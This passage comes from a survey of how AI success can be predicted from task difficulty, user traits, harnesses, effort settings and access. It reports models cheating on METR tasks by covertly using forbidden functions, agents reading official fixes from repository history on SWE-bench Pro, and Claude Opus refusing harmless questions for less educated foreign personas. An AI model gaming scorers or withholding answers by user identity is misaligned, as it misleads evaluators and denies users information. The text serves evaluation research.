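As models solve more of the collection, the choice of statistical method matters more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected those of earlier models less. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of published estimates, warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Estimates above that length depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, as ADeLe's ability estimates do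 above level 5. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relation will stay close to a straight line for longer tasks, and another flat stretch is possible.

### What counts as success

The prediction also depends on the definition of success. Some models cheat on METR's tasks. For example, one task forbids certain programming functions, but models have sometimes used them indirectly in a way the scoring program can't detect. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ only in how they treat cheating. The last column of the table applies the formula to a 24-hour task, assuming a slope of 0.6 in every row.

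| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Predicted chance on a 24-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 34% |
| METR discards the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 72% |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given | over 89% |

The model and the human working time are the same in all three rows, so better information about the task would not settle which prediction is right. Somebody who needs a working program should count cheating as failure, since a cheated test result is useless to them. But the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours reflects both the model's ability and how often it cheats, and a model that stopped cheating might complete some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating runs, which might separate the two, left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not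 consider any of the three figures robust.

Results depend on how outputs are scored, even when no model cheats. Kwa and colleagues normally convert partial scores into success or failure by comparing them with a human result. When they used the partial scores directly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose to nearly two hours, because an average score of 50% is easier to reach than a human-level result half the time. In the study of office work, 60% of outputs were acceptable without edits, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

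Human markers can also disagree. When contractors marked solutions to METR's repository problems, their scores correlated with one another at only 0.5 to 0.6, compared with about 0.9 for the maintainers. If the marks are partly arbitrary, even a perfect description of the task can't predict them well.

### Difficulty as people judge it

Instead of timing people, researchers can ask them how hard a question is. Lexin Zhou, who later worked on ADeLe, and colleagues did this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, models' success on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams fell along a logistic curve as the questions became harder. But the models also made mistakes on easy questions, and people checking the answers did not reliably notice them. Judged difficulty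 could therefore help rank questions by risk, but it gave users no level below which they could safely trust the answers.

Those models are now old, and later results are mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 solved practically all of METR's tasks that take people up to 30 seconds, so very short software tasks may be a safe area for newer models. In the office study, which included models from 2025, the fitted curve gives an acceptance rate of about 73% for one-minute tasks, so more than a quarter of the outputs would still need changes. Neither study asked people to judge difficulty or find hidden mistakes, so neither shows whether people have become better at checking.

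### From test-takers to the world population

A third way to measure difficulty is by the share of people who answer a question correctly, which depends on who takes the test. A geometry question that 70% of fifteen-year-olds answer correctly may be much harder for adults who left school decades ago. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* tries to correct for this by asking language models to estimate the success rate for the world population.

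The researchers give the language model the question and its answer, the observed success rate, and descriptions of both the test-takers and the world population. They instruct it to allow for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language, among other factors. They convert the estimated share *p* of people who succeed into a difficulty level, −log<sub>*B*</sub> *p*. With a base *B* of 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2.

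Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers checked the method on a smaller problem with known answers. They gave language models the success rate of one group, such as the younger participants, and asked them to estimate the rate among all participants.

On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the five language models' estimates were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points for the groups' unadjusted rates. On TIMSS, a more culturally varied international test of school mathematics and science, the models' average errors were 12 to 16 points. Their adjusted estimates also correlated less closely with the true rates on TIMSS, at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, than the unadjusted rates did, at 0.83. This casts doubt on estimates about the whole world, which require a much larger adjustment.

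The estimated world success rates also provide a check on ADeLe's scales, which assume a base of 10. The estimated base is about 32 for volume, 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge. For comprehension it is about 1, meaning that questions with higher comprehension ratings were no harder for people. These figures are rough because the tests contain few questions at the higher levels.

Changing the base only multiplies all the levels on a scale by a constant. This makes practically no difference to an assessor trained on the ratings, because training can adjust a decision tree's thresholds or a logistic regression's weights to compensate. The calibration is more useful for comparing a model's abilities on different scales, or for formulas that subtract demands from abilities and need no training.

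### Where human effort misleads

Human time is a fair substitute for difficulty when what makes a task slow for people also makes a model likely to fail. A long debugging job, for example, has many steps that depend on one another, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. Mertens and colleagues show that a logistic curve of this kind can follow from the number of dependent steps in a task. This may be why human time works better for METR's software tasks than for office work, where a long task may consist of many separate pieces.

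Other tasks are slow for people for reasons that hardly affect a model. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI systems can quickly do some tasks that would take people an extremely long time, while simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics can be quick for people and slow for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian also mention an earlier METR study of questions about videos, in which the time people needed had little relation to whether models succeeded.

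Human working time could lead the predictor to overestimate or underestimate how hard the insurance company's requests are for a language model. Reading a forty-page contract takes a clerk an hour or more, but a model can process it in seconds. An experienced clerk may quickly see that a clause differs from the company's usual practice, which a model can't know unless somebody has written the practice down. For requests like these, the company should time a competent person who is new to the firm, and record separately how much unwritten knowledge each request requires.

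## Members of the public using chatbots for medical decisions

Human working time describes only the task, but results also depend on the chatbot's users, who vary in competence and decide what to type and what to do with the reply. Medicine is a good field for measuring their influence because researchers can give the same case to a model and to a layperson and compare both answers with those of doctors.

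Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran such a comparison with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical situations and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action. Participants chose one of five options, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario, and participants were correct if they named at least one.

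The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions.

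| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

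People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing the right care and worse at naming a relevant condition. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group. If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

### Writing, responding and acting

A user can affect the outcome by writing the request, changing how the model responds, and acting on the answer. The medical study has examples of all three.

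Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition, and in 7 of those 16 the user mentioned more symptoms later. One user seemed to withhold information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it. When the researchers tested the models alone, they supplied all the information needed.

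Small differences between messages could also change the response. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

Users often left out relevant conditions that the chatbot had suggested. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of users named one, so at most about half of the users who saw a relevant condition included it in their answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users named an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

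The scoring probably exaggerates the gap for conditions. Wrong conditions carried no penalty, so longer lists were more likely to include a relevant one, and users gave short lists. The choice of care avoids this problem because each answer was a single option. On that measure, the models alone were right 56% of the time on average, compared with 43% for the participants.

### A predictor that knows only the model and the case

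A predictor that learned only from tests of the models without users would give about a 95% chance that a user names a relevant condition. If 34% of users name one, its Brier score is (0.95 − 0.34)² + 0.34 × 0.66, or about 0.60, which is worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. The same mistake matters much less for the choice of care, where it scores 0.26, compared with 0.245 for predicting the participants' actual average.

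Results from earlier users could correct these averages without any information about the next user. These results have to come from tests with users, because exam scores can't replace such tests. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, about the same medical conditions as the scenarios. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions, but its users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

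A corrected average still gives the same prediction for a nurse and for someone who has never heard of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, because it leaves out information about the user, the *u* in (*i*, *s*, *u*). The researchers asked participants about their education, English fluency, internet habits, medical expertise and experience with language models, and used the answers to check for confounding. A predictor could use the same answers as context features. Medical expertise looks the most promising, because it could help someone mention the right symptoms and recognise the right suggestion.

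Once a person has typed a message, the predictor can also check whether it mentions, for example, when a headache began and how severe it is. This requires no knowledge of the person. The check wouldn't help a health service decide whether to offer a chatbot, since nobody has written any messages yet. It also can't predict whether the person will follow good advice.

The three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. If a model asked questions the way a doctor does, users might mention many of the symptoms they otherwise leave out, but they would still have to choose among its suggestions.

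### Exam questions turned into conversations

The medical study had ten scenarios, too few to show for which kinds of question accuracy falls most when a person is involved. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 multiple-choice questions from the exam collection MMLU. Paid participants answered some questions alone and others after a conversation with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. In each conversation, they had to send the chatbot at least one message and could not copy and paste, so they had to put the question in their own words.

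The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The results for both together come from participants who could use the chatbot without first trying the question alone.

| Subject | Person alone | GPT-4o alone | Both | Person alone | Llama alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78 | 99 | 92 | 81 | 88 | 86 |
| High-school mathematics | 41 | 85 | 70 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
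| College mathematics | 28 | 73 | 52 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 | 97 | 84 | 46 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

Working with a person lowered GPT-4o's accuracy in four of the five subjects. It changed Llama's accuracy little in mathematics and raised it a lot on moral scenarios. As a result, the average gap between the two models shrank from 25 percentage points to 9. A company that compared only the scores the models get without a person would overestimate how much its customers gain from the more expensive model.

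In ChatBench, unlike in the medical study, people did better with a chatbot than without one in nearly every row. Part of the reason is probably that people working alone in ChatBench had promised not to use outside tools, while the medical study's control group could search the internet.

For individual questions, the model's accuracy alone had a correlation of only 0.45 with the accuracy of model and person together. Random variation in the participants' answers would have limited the correlation to about 0.9 even if the two accuracies were really the same. Adding the accuracy of people working alone as a second input raised the correlation to 0.63, which doubles the explained variance from 20% to 40%. This second input measures how hard the question is for people in general and includes no information about the particular person asking.

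Chang and colleagues also looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own but that a participant using it got wrong. In these conversations, GPT-4o gave the correct answer 36% of the time, a wrong answer 21% of the time and no clear answer 43% of the time. So in most of these failures, GPT-4o never gave the participant a correct answer. The participants often asked a related but different question, or left out a number that the problem needed.

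Some participants got correct answers from the model that it rarely gave alone. When participants succeeded on cases that the model alone got right less than 10% of the time, the model had given the correct answer in nearly half of the conversations. In the rest, the participant chose the right option even though the model had not given it. People who had first answered alone corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

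### Simulated users

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment this way, with GPT-4o as the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people. Their choices of care also varied too little, with all ten patients right or all ten wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. How often they named a relevant condition in a scenario was unrelated to how often real participants did.

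Chang and colleagues built their simulator by fine-tuning GPT-4o on participants' messages and final answers from real conversations about 237 questions. They then had it talk to each chatbot about 159 other questions. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of several methods for predicting how accurate real people were when using the chatbots.

| Prediction based on | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-4o: error | Llama: correlation | Llama: error |
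|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 0.49 | 20 | 0.61 | 20 |
| Simulator before training | 0.41 | 19 | 0.39 | 23 |
| Simulator after training | 0.63 | 15 | 0.65 | 17 |

Before training, the simulator rarely made the mistakes people make, so it predicted too much success. Training fixed part of this, but for Llama the correlation was hardly better than with the model alone. The test was also fairly easy, because the withheld questions came from the same five subjects as the training questions, with the same two chatbots and participants from the same pool. A simulator trained on people answering physics questions may not imitate frightened patients well.

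*SimulatorArena* (2025) tested simulated users in mathematics tutoring and document writing. Giving the simulator a profile of what a person knows and how they write raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77. This is evidence that user features help prediction, but the correlation was calculated over 27 group averages, so it doesn't measure how well a profile predicts one person's result.

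Simulated users remain common in new evaluations. For example, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 5 to play users with assigned personas in conversations of up to six turns. Using the same simulator for every model makes the models easier to compare, but the medical results are a good reason to check simulated conversations against those with real users.

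### Traits that change the response

A model may respond differently to the same question depending on who seems to be asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this by placing a short biography before each multiple-choice question. The questions were 1,000 science questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for biographies that differ in country and education.

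| Model and test | No biography | US, high education | Iran, high education | US, low education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
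| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

These biographies hardly changed GPT-4's performance, although another set lowered its SciQ accuracy by 2 to 3 points for less educated users. Llama 3 did much worse on SciQ with every biography, including the highly educated American's, so the extra text itself seems to have been the problem. The traits had a large effect only on Claude Opus. Its SciQ accuracy fell by 4 points for low education and by 1 point for being from Iran, but by 26 points for both together. Adding the separate effects would have predicted a loss of about 5 points.

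The researchers varied English proficiency by using biographies written in fluent or imperfect English. All three models were significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA with the non-native speakers' biographies than with no biography. There was weaker evidence of the same effect on SciQ for Claude and Llama 3.

Refusals account for some of Claude's losses. It refused 3.6% of questions when given no user biography and 10.9% when the biography described a less educated foreign user. It declined to tell a user described as a Russian villager what kind of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat, though it answered "nuclear" without the biography.

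The biographies may exaggerate the effects. A language model wrote most of them, and some read like caricatures, such as a Texan who whittles wood and drops his g's. Few people introduce themselves this way before asking a science question. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that chatbots with memory can collect similar details over many conversations.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the effects of the biographies differed too much between them to support a guess about a 2026 model. Evaluators can test a new model on the same questions with and without the biographies. This requires no human participants, and the resulting differences in accuracy would be a useful system descriptor.

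### Skill with AI as a separate ability

Someone who solves problems well alone may still be poor at getting help from a chatbot. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimated the two skills separately for 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. They used a Bayesian item response model that gives each person two abilities instead of one, *θ* for working alone and *κ* for working with AI.

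An invented example shows why measuring both abilities can be useful. Two people have the same unaided ability (*θ* = 0), but their abilities with AI (*κ*) are 1.5 and 0.5. On a problem with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1, each has a 27% chance of success alone. With AI, the first person's chance is 62% and the second's is 38%, a difference that a test of unaided skill would not detect.

On average, GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B by 23. People who did well alone also did best with AI, but weaker problem-solvers gained more. The ability to see things from another's perspective predicted how well people did with AI, but not how well they did alone. Riedl said in an interview with Northeastern University that this ability affects how people write their prompts, which leads the AI to write better answers. If so, it matters mainly when the user is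 writing the request.

The gains measure improvement over the person alone. Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that this comparison doesn't show whether the AI added to the person's own work or replaced it. In ChatBench, many people using GPT-4o would have scored higher by submitting the answers the model gave on its own. The study of 667 people used the same two models as ChatBench, so the two studies may not be fully independent evidence. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence* (2026) also reports that perspective-taking, along with humility and curiosity, mattered more than cognitive ability or model benchmarks, but describes its results as preliminary.

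A personal *κ* has the same weakness as a system identifier, because a new user has no past results to estimate it from. A short test of perspective-taking could describe new users instead, but it would miss part of the variation. Riedl and Weidmann found that perspective-taking also changes from moment to moment, and that these changes affect the quality of the AI's responses.

### Privacy, unequal treatment and small groups

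The strongest reason to record user traits is that an average can hide a group for whom the system fails. A prediction that Claude Opus would answer 95% of science questions correctly would have been about right for most of the biographies but 26 points too high for the less educated Iranian. Nobody would have noticed that error without a record of who was asking. A health service that knows which patients are likely to get poor results can offer them a nurse instead.

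A company can also use the same prediction to justify worse treatment. If it refuses to answer when the predicted success rate is low, people with little education lose access to information that others get. The prediction could be perfectly accurate in both cases, so improving it won't settle whether its use is fair. If the success rate is low because the model withholds answers it would give to someone else, the accuracy of the prediction doesn't excuse that.

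Privacy is a particular concern in medicine, where a profile could combine a person's nationality and education with their symptoms. Even in a study where participants only answered exam questions, Chang and colleagues replaced identifiers with random strings, searched the conversations for personal details, and removed one person's conversations from the public release. A company can limit the risk by giving the profile to the predictor but not to the chatbot. This also keeps the chatbot from adjusting its answers to the person's traits, unless those traits show in how the person writes.

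Success rates for small groups are hard to estimate precisely. The medical study recruited participants to match the UK population, so a group that makes up 2% of adults would contribute about 12 of the 600 responses for each model, or roughly one per scenario. With a success rate of 34%, the margin of error would be about 27 percentage points either way. Statisticians often move a small group's estimate towards the overall average, which makes it less erratic but also hides a real difference like the one for less educated Iranians. Researchers could instead recruit more people from the group, but this would mean collecting more sensitive data about them.

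A user's knowledge and behaviour may often be better inputs than nationality or education. The profiles that helped in *SimulatorArena* described what people know and how they write. A medical predictor could likewise use the completeness of a message and the user's answers to a few questions about the condition. These features are more closely related to the causes of failure than nationality is, and the service can delete them after the conversation. They can still be proxies for education or English proficiency, so the service would need to test separately whether its predictions are equally good for everyone, using volunteers who agree to state their traits.

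## Agents run with different tools, budgets and settings

Changing an agent's harness, tools or budget can change its score a great deal, even when the model stays the same. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which an agent has to find out by trial and error how each game works and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people.

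ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026 with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations to shorten them, which OpenAI calls compaction.

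| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Cost | Provider Adapter: score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, are the best results for each harness and come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. Effort changed the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but by only about 3 with the Provider Adapter, which had little room for improvement. A predictor therefore can't use one fixed effect of effort for both harnesses. ARC Prize runs each setting once, so chance may partly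 explain why low effort did worse than none.

OpenAI had already tested the same memory features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's results for Astra on non-public games also show an improvement.

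A harness can also contain human knowledge about a particular task. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The first score would be a poor predictor of the second, even though the model was the same.

Leaving out the harness can also distort the gap between two models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and when both models use that harness, the gap is 55 points instead of 92. An assessor trained on the mixed figures would attribute to the model improvements that came from the harness. The system *s* in a prediction therefore has to be the model together with its harness.

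### Separate abilities for models and harnesses

Treating every combination of model and harness as a new system creates a practical problem, because nobody can test them all. A single run of SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems mentioned earlier, costs several hundred dollars. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, therefore extended item response theory by giving the model and the harness an ability each:

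$$P(\text{success})=\sigma(\theta_m+\theta_h-b_j)$$

Here *θ*<sub>*m*</sub> is the model's ability, *θ*<sub>*h*</sub> is the harness's contribution, and *b*<sub>*j*</sub> is the difficulty of task *j*. The next table applies the formula to a task of difficulty 3, using the study's estimates for two models and two harnesses.

| Model | With ForgeCode (0.77) | With Claude Code (−0.71) |
|---|---|---|
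| Claude Opus 4.6 (3.33) | 75% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 (2.70) | 61% | 27% |

In this example, changing the harness matters more than changing the model. The harness estimates are rough, however, because 46 of the 72 harnesses in the analysis occurred only once, which left little basis for separating the harness's effect from the model's. Claude Code's low value comes entirely from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done in a computer terminal.

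For a task that no agent has attempted, the predictor must estimate the difficulty, *b*<sub>*j*</sub>, from a description. Claude Opus 4.6 read each task's issue (the problem description), tests and reference solution, then rated the task on fixed scales, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires. GPT-5.4 explored and rated the code repository. A linear formula then converted 15 of these ratings into a difficulty. Ge and colleagues fitted the formula to tasks whose difficulties they had already calculated from agents' results.

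To test the method on unseen tasks, they divided each benchmark's tasks into five parts and withheld one part at a time. To test it on unseen pairs of model and harness, they withheld agents whose model and harness each appeared in the training data, but never together. In the hardest test, they trained on three benchmarks and predicted results on the fourth. The table gives AUROC.

| Withheld from training | Benchmark | Simple average | Predictor | Upper bound |
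|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| Tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| Model-harness pairs | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Model-harness pairs | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
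| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

SWE-bench Pro is similar to SWE-bench Verified but harder, and GSO tasks involve making existing programs faster. For unseen tasks, the simple average is the agent's success rate. For unseen pairs it is the task's success rate, and for unseen benchmarks it is the model's success rate. The upper bound comes from a predictor fitted to all the results, including the withheld ones.

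Predictions for new pairs came close to the upper bound, partly because other agents had already attempted every task. Predictions for new tasks fell well short of it, so the ratings don't capture much of what makes a task difficult. Ge and colleagues describe the predicted difficulties for the withheld benchmarks as a coarse first estimate. Adding task embeddings to the ratings slightly improved predictions on three of the four familiar benchmarks but made them worse on the withheld benchmarks.

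Some inputs are unavailable in ordinary use. On SWE-bench Verified, language-model ratings based on the issue alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.786. Adding the repository raised it to 0.797, adding the tests to 0.833, and adding the reference solution to 0.845. A benchmark designer has all four inputs, but a company with an unsolved bug has no solution and perhaps no tests, so 0.797 is the more realistic figure for the company. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) also predicts success from the issue text, the repository and the reference solution, but it uses fixed measurements instead of language-model ratings, which can vary when repeated.

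Adding the two abilities is convenient, but the evidence for it is weak. On withheld results from SWE-bench Verified, the sum gave an AUROC of 0.939, only slightly better than the 0.937 from taking the larger of the two. Ge and colleagues warn that the sum may stop working as developers train models together with specialised harnesses. OpenAI's memory features for ARC-AGI-3 are a likely example, since OpenAI says it trains its models to work with them.

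The method can reduce the number of tasks needed to test a new pairing of a known model and harness. It starts from the predicted ability, and a program then chooses tasks on which the agent's predicted chance of success is near 50%, because those results are the most informative. Before the agent had run any tasks, the estimate was as accurate as one based on about ten randomly chosen tasks. This advantage disappeared after about 40 tasks. The method can't provide this starting estimate for a new model or harness, because the predictor identifies models and harnesses only by name.

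### Reasoning effort and token budgets

Many developers now let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on eight models, keeping the tasks, prompts and harness the same. For five of the models, the table shows the percentage of 89 tasks solved in Terminal-Bench 2.1, an update of the benchmark above. The last column shows results at the highest setting the researchers tested.

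| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3 | 57.3 | 64.0 | 70.8 | 75.3 |
| Inkling | 42.7 | 31.5 | 29.2 | 36.0 | 37.1 |
| Kimi K3 | not offered | 77.5 | not tested | 80.9 | 73.0 |

Each model attempted each task once per setting, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Luna's 31-point gain is too large to be chance, but Claude Sonnet 5 did as well with reasoning switched off as at its highest setting. A predictor that learned the effect of reasoning effort from Luna would greatly overestimate how much it helps Sonnet.

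The same setting label, such as "high", can refer to different mechanisms. Some developers train a model to respond to a word in its instructions, while others penalise the model during training for exceeding a token budget. The label is therefore more a name than a measurement. Token limits are easier to compare across models, although two models may still use the same number of tokens differently.

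It is even harder to predict from the effort setting whether a model will solve a particular task. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from high to extra high, it solved five new tasks and failed eight it had solved before. In a separate test with four runs per task, such reversals happened about as often as expected by chance. The models also could not reliably choose the right effort for themselves from a task's description.

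In most experiments, the gains from a larger budget shrink or disappear as the budget grows. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a web-browsing agent succeeded on about 24.3% of tasks with 256 thinking tokens, 32.5% with 8,192, and about 26% with 16,384. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that an agent's success rate rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high effort and then stopped rising. Even when more effort raised the success rate, 69% of the additional tokens went to tasks whose outcome did not change.

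The benefit of extra tokens also depends on how the agent uses them. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that were tasked with improving another model's benchmark scores. On school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents used additional tokens to refine their initial strategy, even when the task needed a different one. Token budget should therefore be most useful as a predictor when the agent's first approach is sound but unfinished.

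Effort affects the price of a run as well as the expected error, and both matter for routing. The price per token is public, but the number of tokens is unknown until the run ends. On the SWE-bench Pro problems that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, its average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. To route requests to agents, the company in the first section would need a second predictor to estimate cost.

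### Access, limits and retries

An agent's access to information can change what its success rate measures. In the original version of SWE-bench Pro, an agent could find the official fix for a problem in the repository's history. Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access to approved sources of software packages. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on 44 problems at extra-high effort then fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. With each model at its highest effort setting, the restrictions lowered the success rates of all eight models by 11 to 30 percentage points.

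The restriction also removed the measured gain from higher effort. In the original environment, GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at extra high. In the restricted one, it scored 59.1% at both. In the original environment, it had read the official fix on 15.9% of the problems at low effort and 75.0% at extra high, so looking up answers more often may explain much of the improvement. With only 44 problems, the comparison could have missed a smaller real benefit of effort. Still, an assessor trained on the original results would probably overestimate the benefit of high effort on a company's private code, where there is no published fix to find.

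Both the time allowed and the time used should be recorded. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents had 12 hours to build software that serves a language model efficiently, and were scored on the income the software could earn. Despite instructions to use all the time, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped after 3.8 hours at low effort, 7.2 at high, 9.4 at medium and 10.9 at extra high. Longer runs earned more, so medium effort earned more than high. GPT-6.1 Sol misread the elapsed time in one run and stopped after 7.5 hours. Only the 12-hour limit is known before a run, so a predictor would also have to estimate how much of that time the agent will use.

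Cost and computing speed can also limit agents. Sun and colleagues stopped runs on SWE-bench Pro after 250 model calls and followed a rule that counts a correct solution as a failure if it cost more than $5. On Terminal-Bench, they gave some models three, five or nine times the usual time because of the service that hosted them. Without the extra time, a slow server could have made a capable model look weak.

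Letting an agent try again can also raise its success rate. Sun and colleagues started each agent at its lowest effort and repeated the task at the highest effort if an external check rejected the first result. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 83.0%, when it always used the highest tested effort, to 88.6%, and the total cost fell by 17%. Part of the gain comes from having a second attempt. The method also requires a reliable check, which the insurance company would not have for most of its contract questions.

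Safeguards belong on the list because a refusal can count as a wrong answer, as it did when Sun and colleagues scored GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A filter may block a chemistry question that the model could have answered. Tools need their own entry even when they are turned off. ARC Prize states in each test configuration whether a model can run code or search the web, and leaves web search off because it could leak the hidden tasks.

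### Tendencies as well as abilities

An agent's tendencies, as well as its abilities, affect whether it solves a problem or looks up the answer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* offers a way to add these tendencies, called propensities, to a performance predictor. More ability should never make success less likely, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. For example, a model can miss good opportunities by never taking risks or accept bad bets by being reckless.

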